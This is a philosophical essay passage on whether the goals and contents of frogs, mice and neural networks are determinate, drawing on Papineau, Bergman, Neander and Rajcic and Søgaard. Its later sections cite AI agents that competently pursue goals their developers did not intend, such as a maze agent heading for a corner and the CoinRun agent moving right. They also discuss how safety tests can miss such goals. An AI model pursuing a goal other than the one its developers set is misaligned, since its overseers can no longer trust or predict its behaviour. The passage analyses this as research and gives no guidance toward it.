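Papineau's *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, argues that philosophers disagree about what the frog's signal represents because there is no fact for them to discover. In his view, only a creature with beliefs and desires has states with definite contents. He compares people with two imaginary kinds of creature. Simpletons respond to each stimulus with a fixed behaviour, as philosophers suppose frogs do. Super-brains work out which action would leave them the most offspring, and do that. People resemble neither, and Papineau uses his own fondness for beer as an example. Unlike a simpleton, he stops going to a bar at seven o'clock once he learns that it doesn't sell beer. He also keeps drinking beer after learning that it hinders his reproductive success, which a super-brain would not do.

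Both observations are separating cases. The first separates the beer from the bar, and the second separates the beer from having offspring.

Papineau uses this flexibility to work out what a desire is for. A hungry person will lift her spoon if she believes there is food on it, or walk to the cupboard if she believes the food is there. Her movements vary with her beliefs, but the desire is supposed to get food into her stomach whatever she believes, so that is what the desire is for. The contents of beliefs then follow from the contents of desires. If an animal wanted a fly, not just any food, and a certain belief made it shoot out its tongue, the belief would be that a fly was within reach, because only a fly would satisfy the desire.

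This method works well for long chains of causes, but it doesn't help when two results coincide. When the cheese was always in the corner, the maze agent's routes varied, but every route led to both the cheese and the corner.

Papineau still considered the frog's signal indeterminate in 2003. He reversed this verdict in *Teleosemantics* (2016), though he continued to deny that frogs have desires. One visual channel guides a frog's hunting, another helps it avoid obstacles and a third makes it jump away from threats, and brain damage can disable one of these abilities without the others. The hunting system's own job is to catch flying insects. If the frog catches an insect but fails to swallow or digest it, some other part may be at fault. Papineau concludes that the signal, as a component of the hunting system, means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

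Bergman objects that the frog has no other part whose job is to avoid poisonous insects, so by Papineau's reasoning the hunting system's job could be to catch non-poisonous ones. Papineau's later view gives a single answer only if there is one correct way to divide a frog into parts and describe what each part is for.

### Several contents at once

In 2021, Bergman defended the view that Papineau had given up, and argued that the frog's indeterminacy is mild. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a severe kind. He pointed out that a person's past uses of a word fit endlessly many rules for using it in future, so if past use alone gave the word its meaning, any future use could count as correct. Vagueness is much less damaging. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but calling a man with a full head of hair bald is plainly wrong. Bergman thinks the frog's signal is more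 like "bald". It may be about flies, food or small dark moving things, but nobody thinks it is about distant helicopters. A talking frog could still plan its next meal with a sentence that was indeterminate in this way.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, kept the conclusion but dropped the argument from vagueness. The frog's signal clearly meets the conditions for having each of several contents, whereas for a vague word such as "tall", it is unclear whether any precise content, such as "at least 180 centimetres tall", meets the conditions.

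On Bergman's view, the signal has several contents, each specifying one respect in which a present snap can resemble the snaps that fed the frog's ancestors, so correctness comes in degrees. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right that there is something small and dark but wrong that there is food. So a creature can make mistakes even if its signals have no single content. But the contents also include the image on the frog's retina, which hardly anyone wants to count, and Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or look for a theory that excludes it.

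Bergman does not think the indeterminacy spreads to human thought, and explains why with an imaginary frog that can learn. After swallowing some unpleasant pellets, the frog stops responding to small dark things that follow the pop of an air gun. If its signal meant only "something small, dark and moving", the frog would now be missing some of the things the signal is about, even though it had become a better hunter. It is more natural to say that the signal was always about flies or food and that the frog got better at recognising them.

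People can learn that there is a fly in the kitchen by seeing it, hearing it or being told, and they may respond by opening a window, covering the butter or fetching a newspaper. The belief isn't tied to any one cue or response, but all these uses of it depend on there being a fly. Bergman admits that the argument is impressionistic, and notes Peter Schulte's objection that the content of the learning frog's signal might change as the frog learns. If the argument works, it doesn't depend on biology, so a network that drew on many kinds of evidence and used the results in many ways could have contents more definite than a frog's.

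### Which cheese?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard extend the doubts to AI in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal might be to eat that piece, to eat any cheese or to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now, or be just as happy to claim it now and eat it later. This is the problem of granularity. If we describe a goal as a list of conditions the mouse is trying to bring about, we need some way to distinguish that goal from one with an extra condition.

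Other researchers had proposed that a mouse's decisions are directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict them by assuming the mouse is doing its best to achieve that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard test this by replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, so the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it was trying to get there. Examining the mouse's brain may not help either, because a mouse might search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on its surroundings.

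Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals from the weights of artificial networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuitable, but they suspect the classifiers failed because so many arrangements of weights can serve any one goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

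The experiment gives this conclusion very little support. Imagine a network that multiplies its input by one weight, multiplies the result by a second weight, and answers "yes" if the output is above zero. One task is to answer "yes" to positive numbers, and the other is to answer "yes" to negative numbers:

| First weight | Second weight | Output when the input is 1 | Says "yes" to |
|---|---|---|---|
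| 2 | 3 | 6 | positive numbers |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | positive numbers |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | negative numbers |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | negative numbers |

For either task, each of the two weights can equally well be positive or negative. The signs indicate the task only by whether they match, so no linear classifier can sort these four networks correctly. A non-linear classifier could learn this, but a larger network has many more weights to combine, and 1,000 examples may be too few. Anyone could still find out which task a network had learned by giving it the number 1.

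Rajcic and Søgaard are right that different weights can serve the same goal, but this doesn't make the goal unclear, just as it's clear that a clock keeps time even though different arrangements of cogs could do the same. Their networks also only sorted points into classes, and on Butlin's account, a network that learns from labels in this way has a function but no goal.

They accept that some measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice. For safety, they recommend observing how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems want. But such a simulation will reveal a dangerous difference between two possible goals only if it includes a situation where those goals would lead to different behavior.

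### Whether content can be just a gloss

Some philosophers hold that contents are not real but that scientists should keep attributing them because doing so is useful, and that the best attribution depends on what the scientists want to explain. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that this view turns out to be one of the positions it was meant to avoid.

Her example is a toad, which hunts long things that move lengthwise, as worms do. It will also go after a strip of cardboard that moves this way. A pragmatist might choose the content to suit the science, much as Goode and Griffiths did for the frog. The content would be prey for ecology, food for explaining how hunting keeps the toad alive, and something worm-like for explaining its vision.

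Neander points out that a scientist's aim of explaining vision is itself a mental state with content. A pragmatist who leaves such aims unexplained seems to treat content as a basic feature of the world, as dualists do. If pragmatists expect science to do without content eventually, they are eliminativists who accept it for now. If they expect content to remain useful in the long run, it is hard to see why they deny that it is real.

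The objection about aims has less force against someone who treats only the goals of networks as a matter of interpretation, because they can take the engineers' thoughts for granted. Neander would still ask them to explain those thoughts. Her last point does apply to networks. If "it goes for the coin" predicts a network's moves better than "it goes to the end" wherever we put the coin, something about the network must explain why. In the corridor, the explanation was the relative size of two parameters.

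Neander's argument doesn't refute Bergman, who thinks all the frog's contents are real. She allows that if two scientific methods explained the toad equally well, it might really have one content relative to each method. But she doubts that all three descriptions of the toad are rivals. The toad doesn't need the concept of prey, even though an ecologist needs it to describe what toads do. Similarly, an engineer's correct description of a network as earning reward doesn't show that the network has reward as its goal.

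### Definite between some goals and not others

We can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. Instead of asking what a system's goal is, we can ask whether it is one thing or another. The answer is definite if the two candidates call for different actions in some situations and the system would reliably do what one of them requires. A system's goal can then be determinate between some candidates and indeterminate between others. For a hungry mouse, two simple tests would be enough to separate the three goals:

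| Test | That piece of cheese | Any cheese | Relief from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cheese for another piece | gives up | carries on | carries on |
| Put bread closer than the cheese | passes the bread | passes the bread | eats the bread |

If the mouse keeps going after we swap the piece of cheese for another, and ignores the bread, it is after cheese rather than that particular piece or food in general. We don't know whether it would accept goat's cheese, but we can rule out bread without knowing this, just as we can know that a town lies north of a river without knowing its exact position. If no possible situation separates two descriptions of the mouse's goal, nothing the mouse could do depends on which we choose.

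Real systems are often less clear-cut. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied chose between the cheese and the corner partly based on distance, so its goal was not determinately one or the other across all mazes, although it may have been determinately the cheese at a particular distance.

We also have to decide which situations count. Fodor had the same trouble saying which imaginary ponds were similar enough to the real one. If we include every possible situation, some will scramble the network's input or damage the network, and we will learn little about its goal from what it does then. The range we choose depends on what we want to know, so Dennett is right that our interests play a part, but they do not affect what the system would do within that range.

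A more serious objection is that the proposal seems to leave no room for mistakes. Real frogs snap at pellets as readily as at flies, so the proposal implies that frogs are after small dark moving things, and that a frog with a pellet in its stomach got what it wanted. Mistakes become possible when a system can correct itself. Suppose an agent picks up a brass coin, examines it, puts it down and goes on looking for a gold one. Its later behaviour shows that picking up the brass coin was a mistake.

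The proposal implies that if an agent could never tell gold from brass, its goal is indeterminate between them. The proposal still allows that a prospector who can't tell gold from pyrite by looking wants gold specifically, because she would throw away her find if an expert told her it was pyrite. A network with no comparable way of finding out would be more like the frog.

This limited kind of determinacy is enough to predict the system's behavior within the chosen range. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout that range, we can use either. The choice may matter once engineers give the system new abilities or put it in a new environment.

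We can call a system misaligned without knowing its goal. We need only a standard, which its developers or users supply, and evidence that the system competently does something else. The CoinRun agent did not do what its developers wanted, whether its goal was to move right or to get away from the start. Establishing that a system is aligned is much harder, because we would have to rule out every goal that leads to unacceptable actions within the range, including goals nobody has thought of. Sometimes the standard itself is indefinite, as it may be for an agent that collects brass tokens if its developer never considered them.

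We cannot use the proposal to tell whether a system has a goal of its own. If a ball rolls north down a hill, we can turn the slope around to find out whether it is "after" the north or the bottom. The ball will roll south, but it doesn't want to reach the bottom. Papineau's comparison with simpletons suggests a stricter test, whether a system achieves the same result by different means as its information changes. The maze agents pass this test to some extent, since they find their way through mazes with unfamiliar walls. Some philosophers would also require a suitable history, or an internal state that represents the goal. Moving the cheese will not settle the disagreement about what it takes to have a goal.
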